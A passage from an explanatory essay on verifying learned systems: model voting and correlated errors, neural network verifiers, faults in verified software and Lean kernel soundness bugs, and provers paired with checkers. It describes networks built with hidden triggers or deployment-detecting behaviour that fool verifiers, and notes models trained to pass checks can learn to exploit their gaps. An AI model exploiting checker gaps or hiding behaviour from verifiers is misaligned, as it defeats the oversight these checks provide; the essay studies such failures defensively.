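Suppose each vote is wrong 0.2% of the time, close to the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured. Accepting the first vote would give about 2,100 errors in the million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 1.5% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would raise this to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

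This is the best available answer to compounding errors, but the calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model chooses the right move only 40% of the time at some step, and the same wrong move otherwise, waiting for a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right move to 23%, and a longer lead reduces it further. The experiment succeeded because no step in the puzzle had this problem. The researchers had also divided the task into identical small steps and supplied a strategy they knew was correct, which is not possible for most tasks.

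Patel and colleagues justify treating the votes as independent by citing different random seeds and different models. A new seed changes the random choices a model makes while answering, but not what the model has learned. If it has learned the rule "larger" instead of "at least as large", every vote on an equal pair will be wrong. Using several models helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

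Scaling can therefore make voting among models less useful even as each model becomes more accurate. If all the models make the same mistake on 1% of steps, adding votes can't raise the chance of completing 100 steps correctly above 36.6%. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it can accept one correct answer however many models give a wrong one.

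## Proofs about trained networks

Once training stops, a network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations. A proof about those operations can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have produced many such proofs since 2017. The methods work best on small networks with few input variables, and most properties proved so far are much weaker than correctness.

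### Bounding the output

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The fastest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to give 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

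*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter method, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For any s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2. If s is x₁ − x₂, the upper limits for ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) add up to (s + 1)/2 + (−s + 1)/2 = 1, which proves the property. But straight lines can also be too loose. A network that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) always outputs 0, but enclosing the two units separately can only prove that the output is at most 1/2.

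Both methods are sound but incomplete, so a property they fail to prove may still be true. Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample. It can do this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first ReLU gives 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Within each case the network is linear, so standard optimization software can find its exact maximum quickly.

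Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them can create up to 2ⁿ cases. Modern verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute. Where the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the case on one unit and computes the bounds again. The bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off within a case, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An algorithm that always did this quickly could also quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution, such as deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that encode this logic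 problem. Half of each network evaluates a list of conditions, and the other half rejects any input other than 0 or 1, so finding a counterexample to the stated property means finding values that satisfy every condition.

Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case, but this result still means that scaling can make verification harder. Developers add units to reduce errors, and each extra unit can double the number of cases to check. Donaldson expects language models to help write proofs, but doubts that they can fundamentally change the limits on automatic methods like these.

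### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had gone wrong, the failure rate could have been as high as 2 in a million by the rule of three.

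Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking nearly all of them. To search for a counterexample, it starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

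| Property | Networks checked | Result | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
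| "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| Three other properties | 1 for each | All proved | 83 |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The settled cases took about ten days of computing. The 35 refutations in the third row arose because the specification was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away, and this was judged acceptable.

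The proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters, but none of the ten properties guarantees that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft move, which other researchers have used to verify the non-neural version of the system.

### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify networks. In 2025, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. Some of the ACAS Xu tasks originally took days, and the organizers now allow 116 seconds for each.

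The largest network among the 2025 tasks, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some networks in another set of tasks have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of the parameters are zero. Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers, because their designers shrank them so that verifiers could handle them, and they label about 60% of images correctly on a test with ten kinds of object. Dolcetti and colleagues note that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and report that training a network to be easier to certify often makes it much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

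Verifiers can have bugs. A correct result in the competition earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. By the strictest count, which includes any missing counterexamples, α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results and the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had five. Nobody knows the right answer to most tasks, so a mistake is usually found only when another tool finds a counterexample. One set of tasks therefore contains hidden counterexamples, and any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make a verifier's bugs matter much less.

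### Certificates from random noise

Another approach gives up certainty to handle much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common label has probability at least p₁ and every other label has probability at most p₂. Then no change to the original image smaller than

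R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

For example, if σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, R is about 0.64. Changing the image shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which can't reduce a 90% share to less than 50%. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so the number of ReLUs doesn't matter.

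Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so developers have to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The resulting guarantee for each image is statistical, but it is stronger than a test result because the developers generate the sampled noise themselves. They don't have to assume anything about which images will turn up in use or how an attacker will choose a small change.

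On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 49% of test images were labeled correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, alters each by about a third of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. The certificate also applies only to the vote, which takes thousands of times as much computation as running the network once.

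### What the proved properties leave out

These certificates concern local robustness, the most common property in the field. Local robustness requires that two nearly identical images, like those in the earlier example, get the same label, but that label may still be wrong.

Engineers could write down useful properties for ACAS Xu because its five inputs have physical meanings. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually receive, but that for most tasks nobody can define that set precisely. Researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, such a region, if it allows each value to change by one brightness step, covers about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images.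 Most of that space is meaningless static, so covering a tiny share might be enough, but nobody can specify which share contains all the images of pedestrians.

The regions can also be tiny in physical terms. In one set of VNN-COMP tasks, a camera moves around a room, and a typical task covers a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set covers larger changes by using a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then tries to prove that the first network's estimate of the distance is close to the chosen one. Such a proof covers countless different pictures, but it applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce everything the camera might see.

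Verification of language has a similar gap. In the competition's safety tasks for chatbots, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The proof covers only the small network, so it can show that every list in a given region gets the same label, but not that every rewording of a sentence falls in that region.

Where people can write specifications, verification finds errors that other methods miss. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The models combine many decision trees, which split on simple thresholds, so a solver can check them exactly. They were trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking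 and distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. Kumar checked four rules:

- If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model predicts no sliding.
- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- If the shaking is weak and the free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away, the model predicts no sliding.
- The model also predicts no sliding in the same conditions on flat ground. (This follows from the third rule, and helps to show how serious a violation is.)

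The most accurate of the main models was right 82.5% of the time and broke all four rules. During training, developers can force a model of this type to treat stronger shaking as riskier. With this constraint, the model followed the second rule but still broke the other three, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. Accuracy tests were unlikely to reveal the violations of the third rule, because only four sites in the data met its conditions.

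None of the 33 models that Kumar compared was both more than 80% accurate and obedient to all four rules. A good model need not break the rules, since a few lines of handwritten code could override it wherever the first, third and fourth apply. The rules exclude some absurd predictions, but a model that always predicts no sliding would obey all four and be right at only 58% of the sites.

### Rounding errors

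Most proofs about networks treat parameters and calculations as exact real numbers, but computers running a network round them, usually to about seven significant digits. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100 million plus 1 rounds to 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1.

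In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organizers scored the results twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth. Reluplex has a related weakness because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It regularly measures the accumulated error and corrects any that grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

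Attackers can exploit the gap. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted images until a complete verifier could only just prove that the network was robust around them. They then found nearby inputs that the proof covered but the real network misclassified. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a hidden switch that relies on very large and very small numbers. Because of rounding, the verifier missed the switch and declared the network robust, although anyone who knew the trigger could change the network's answers.

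Zombori and colleagues found that changing the parameters by tiny random amounts defeats their own attack. Jia and Rinard argue that verifiers must account for all the rounding, and some tools round every bound in the safe direction. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that these bounds enclose the exact result, while the deployed network computes a rounded one. They fooled every verifier they tested with networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently once deployed.

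These failures came from inputs or networks designed to cause them. A proof's conclusion still holds for the real network if the proof shows that the right label outscores the others by a wide margin and a separate calculation shows that rounding can't eliminate that margin. But the calculation has to cover every order of operations the hardware might use, and few published proofs include one. Cordeiro and colleagues want researchers either to verify the program that runs or to prove that their guarantees also hold for it.

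### Using an understanding of the network

A verifier with no information about how a network works has to search through cases, but someone who understands the network may be able to write a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

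There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers if each number can take 64 values, and a computer can try them all. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ lists, which is too many to try. But the researchers found that these transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof can therefore check how the network treats small groups of numbers and combine the results, instead of trying every list.

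Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible lists. This is average-case correctness, but proved rather than estimated from samples. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better bounds. The main difficulty was that a trained network never follows its algorithm perfectly. The leftover errors are small and have no obvious pattern, so a short proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly cancel out.

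Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They explained the ReLU layer well enough to bound its behaviour without checking every input. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways to rearrange five objects. For 45% of the networks they trained, their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy that took less computation than trying every input. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound, so attempting a proof is a good test of whether an explanation is complete.

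All these tasks have a known right answer, and a programmer could solve any of them in a few lines of code. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole large language model, or a specification to prove it meets.

### Verifying the software that runs a network

A proof can also cover the software that runs the network. Donaldson and his collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, recently started Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves language models to many users at once. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds it.

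This software has an unusually clear specification. It should compute the known mathematical function that maps a transformer's parameters and the preceding text to the model's output. Doing so efficiently is complicated because the software processes many users' requests together, stores intermediate results in scattered blocks of memory and reuses them when two requests begin with the same text. Mistakes could let one user's request affect another's or crash the whole service. Donaldson hopes that language models will write much of the proof and that a proof assistant will check it.

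Model size is much less of an obstacle here, because the same proof can apply whatever values the parameters have. For the same reason, the proof can't show that the model's answers are right. If a model has learned the wrong rule for comparing numbers, even fully verified software will apply that rule.

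## The fault record of verified software

Researchers have proved conventional programs correct for decades, and others have searched the verified systems for faults. In three well-documented searches, they found faults in every system, but none in the code that the proofs covered. Since July 2026, AI models have helped find a series of faults in a proof checker. These faults are more serious because they can make the checker accept a false proof.

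### A verified compiler

A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program by mistranslating it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that would have broken even the comparison program. The version of the GCC compiler shipped with one release of the Ubuntu operating system mistranslated a small function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

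Yang and colleagues looked for such faults with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. It avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has one right result. The tester translates the program with several compilers, runs every version and compares the results. If one compiler's version gives a different result from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault. In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

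One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had written it in Rocq and proved that a translated program behaves like the original. Csmith found wrong translations there too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, it could find none at all in the version then under development, after about six years of processor time. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' comment that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they found in all the other compilers. (The middle end is the part that rearranges a program to make it faster.)

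This is good evidence for the proof, because all the compilers were tested in the same way. But Csmith's programs did not use strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or several other features of C. A CompCert developer, commenting on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, also says that Csmith later made CompCert stop with an internal error in some cases. CompCert's theorem allows this, since it covers only programs that the compiler successfully translates.

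### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several computers so that it still works when one fails. The computers follow a protocol that must handle crashes and late or lost messages, and such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months reading the code, injecting network and disk errors, and checking for bugs already known from other systems.

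"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Mature systems without proofs, by contrast, had many protocol bugs. Eleven of the 16 were in unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's proved code depended on a reliable network, but the code around it sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one.

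Two bugs were in the specification or its tests. IronFleet's specification allowed a duplicated request to be executed twice, so the proof did not protect against that. The last three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool report that a faulty program was correct.

The components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built tests for such components, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can make testing more efficient, because testers can concentrate on the proof's assumptions. The study excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it doesn't show how common those are.

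### A compression program written by AI agents

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the program by an agent running Anthropic's Claude. The proofs and documentation had been removed first, because the agent might have given up on code that it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 105,823,818 random tests. They revealed no memory faults, such as writing past the end of a reserved block, in the proved code.

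The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This part didn't check the recorded size of an archive's contents. When a 156-byte file listed a size of several billion gigabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed a program to write far more. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this fault, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because all such proofs assume the runtime works.

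The clean result from 105 million tests of the proved code is less impressive than it sounds, because Lean's design prevents most memory faults in any program, even without proofs. The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only data lean-zip compressed itself, not files an attacker has altered.

Customers may not know which parts of a product have been proved correct. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software describes publishing five vulnerabilities in CE Labs’ cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both could be right if Symbolic Software uses "verified code" to mean the whole product and CE Labs uses it to mean only the functions with proofs.

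### When compiled code disagrees with the logic

Lean's kernel normally evaluates an expression by following the logical definitions, which can be slow. A user can tell it to accept the result of compiled code instead. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out, this adds the entire compiler to the trusted base, and compiler faults have led to proofs of false statements.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding such a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem,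 which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

A careful user could have spotted the problem by having Lean list what the proof depends on, because the list includes the extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part within about three hours and the rest within five days.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A fault in the kernel itself leaves no such trace. The Collatz conjecture is that any whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it and listed no unusual assumptions. So did a copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

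Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel. He reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug as issue #14576. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes at length from the account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of new data types. Such a definition can use an existing type that has a blank to fill in, called a parameter. For instance, "list of …" has one parameter, and a programmer can define a tree as a list of smaller trees. To check a definition like this, the kernel builds a temporary helper definition with the blank filled in. But if the existing type's contents never used the parameter, it disappeared from the helper, so the kernel never checked the expression filling the blank. An expression that treated one type of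 data as another could get through, and Kumar's disproof used one to create a contradiction.

People writing Lean in the ordinary way could not have done this by accident, because another part of Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. The disproof used a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

Nanoda did check the expression, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked one field out of a record, nanoda did not check that it named the right type of record. The disproof placed an expression with this error where Lean's kernel would not check it. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the current version contained a fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

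De Moura's team had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura's reaction, "This is going to keep happening," and says that anyone who had relied on Lean for a safety or security certificate would still need to recheck the proofs with the new kernel.

Earlier that month, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it on July 22. The release notes of August 10 and August 21 bring the total to at least eight soundness faults in the kernel and the software around it. The August 21 notes also confirm the worry about GMP, the arithmetic library that Lean's kernel uses for large numbers. Older versions of GMP contain bugs that could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and some official Lean releases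 had included such a version.

Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light, have also contained soundness bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that someone may find a new one in Isabelle tomorrow.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three of the August faults, which he had found with the company's internal models. According to Lean, all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to people who check only their own. Average and worst-case error differ here too, because a kernel can correctly check every proof that people write in good faith and still accept an invalid one that a machine finds by searching for anything the kernel will accept.

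### What independent kernels add

More and more results depend on these checkers alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organization that develops Lean checked it by machine and declared "full confidence" in it.

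The article argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The faults that Lean's developers fixed in July and August 2026 support this only in part:

| Fault in Lean's official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | Old copy accepted the disproof because of a different bug | Had the same bug |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a statement that can be proved | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
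| Answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| Overflowing counter that could corrupt memory | Not affected | Not reported |

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers copied that part of the official kernel's design. Nanoda, a separate program, also had the fault in the second row. These kernels can therefore fail together, like the programs that Knight and Leveson's separate teams wrote.

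Still, checking a proof with several kernels works better than having several models vote. If a user requires every kernel to accept a proof, a false proof gets through only when all of them wrongly accept it, and a kernel that wrongly rejects a true proof causes only delay. In the first two rows, an up-to-date copy of at least one other kernel would probably have rejected the false proof.

The developers can also learn from each other's mistakes. Lean runs a site where anyone can submit a kernel, and disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* comes from a false proof that nanoda once accepted. Nanoda had compared the rules supplied with the proof against themselves instead of working out the correct rules separately. The site now runs that test on every kernel.

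Another option is to prove the checker correct. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes a proof that covers a small theorem prover, with a kernel of about 2,000 lines, and the roughly 7,000 machine instructions of the system that runs it. Users then no longer need to trust either separately, but they still need to trust the checker of that proof, which is the regress Dijkstra described.

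### What a proof costs

Most software has no proof because proofs have taken so much work. One of the best-known exceptions is seL4, the core of an operating system. Donaldson cites figures of 8,700 lines of C for seL4 and about 200,000 lines for its proof development, or 23 for every line of C. CompCert, a compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines that define the languages involved and 32,000 lines of proof.

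Verifying larger projects may take disproportionately more work. A study of seL4 and other large proofs suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long.

The work also continues after the first proof, because changing a program usually means changing its proof. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, verifying the system again took about a person-year.

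More automatic tools save some of this work but can be unpredictable. Amazon Web Services uses Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications and hints, and a solver looks for the proofs. The solver relies on rules of thumb, so even renaming a variable can make it fail to find a proof that it found before. Amazon's engineers have reported that verified code stopped verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. In the company's access-control system, the problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed releases. These failures leave developers without a current proof, though they don't make the software wrong. All these figures come from before language models could write much of a proof, and such models are now reducing the work.

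### Do program proofs deserve trust?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted the maintenance problem in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. The seL4 team's experience suggests they were too pessimistic. Verifying one new feature took a person-year, which is a lot of work but much less than the original proof required.

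De Millo and colleagues mainly objected that proofs about programs would never earn the kind of trust that mathematicians place in theorems. Mathematicians come to accept a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, used the result and found no mistake. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would read them.

Defenders of verification reply that a machine can check the details, so people only need to examine the specification and the rest of the trusted base. Many projects share the same checker, and it receives the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues had in mind. In the Collatz case, someone found the fault in three days. The reply is weaker for specifications, which are often unique to one project. IronFleet's published specification, for example, had a gap.

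De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that real programs are full of patches and improvised fixes. Yang and colleagues noticed a related problem in ordinary compilers, where nobody had written down precisely what many of the optimizations should check. Those optimizations can't be verified until someone does.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because the machine's rules are true by definition. But a real computer is a physical object, and only observation can show that it follows those rules. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a real computer will do. Hähnle makes a similar point by distinguishing between a program and code.

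Verification researchers can accept this and reply that their proofs are conditional on the trusted base, which they can also make smaller. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* describes how researchers translated both seL4's C code and its compiled instructions into logic, then proved that the instructions do only what the C code allows. The guarantee no longer depends on the compiler, but it still depends on the processor following its published description. The evidence for that comes from testing and use, and has the limits of such evidence.

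Fetzer's objection applies equally to learned systems. A trained network also runs on a physical processor, so anyone who relies on it has to make the same assumption about the hardware and also trust what the network has learned.

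## Learned systems that propose and checkers that decide

For decades, verification was rare because proofs took so much work to write. Language models can now do much of that work, and they don't have to be reliable. A learned system proposes a proof, or a program together with a proof about it, and a sound checker accepts or rejects the proposal. If the checker rejects it, the system tries again. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies this method to security software. It treats the AI agent as an unreliable producer of code and gives it no role in deciding whether the code is correct.

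### Coverage and correctness

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts at a problem. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. A sound checker picks out the valid proofs, so the user never has to look at the failed attempts.

Even occasional mistakes by the checker change this picture. Suppose it accepts every good attempt but also 0.1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 1,000 good ones and about 99 bad ones, so 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts 1% of the bad ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't change these shares, and harder problems make them worse:

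| Model's success rate per attempt | Wrong answers among those accepted, if the checker accepts 0.1% of bad attempts | The same, if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99% |

With a sound checker, every entry in the table would be zero. Scaling the model therefore increases coverage, the share of problems that get an answer, while the checker ensures that the answers are correct. When the checker is faulty, a better model also reduces the share of wrong answers, but never to zero.

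Many checks in use are much weaker than those in the table. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a tool that relies partly on a language model's judgement and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. It also cites an audit that found faults in 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs that an automatic optimization system had accepted. A model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to exploit gaps in that check, so a false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be too low.

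The 99.3% figure holds only if the attempts are independent and each has some chance of success. A model that lacks the necessary idea can fail every time. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, one recent system solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. It failed on more than nine problems out of ten, but a checker rejected the wrong proofs, so the failures used only computing time. Without the checker, mathematicians might have had to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find the right ones.

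### AlphaProof and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this method. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned by trial and error, with Lean as the judge:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.
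2. AlphaProof searched for proofs of these statements.
3. Lean checked the attempts.
4. Training made the choices that had led to valid proofs more likely, and the search began again.

Mistranslation did little harm here because a statement that differs from the original problem is still something to prove, and Lean can still check any proof of it.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variations and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved 15 percentage points more of the problems this way than with a long search. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points,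 enough for a silver medal, though the computation took days.

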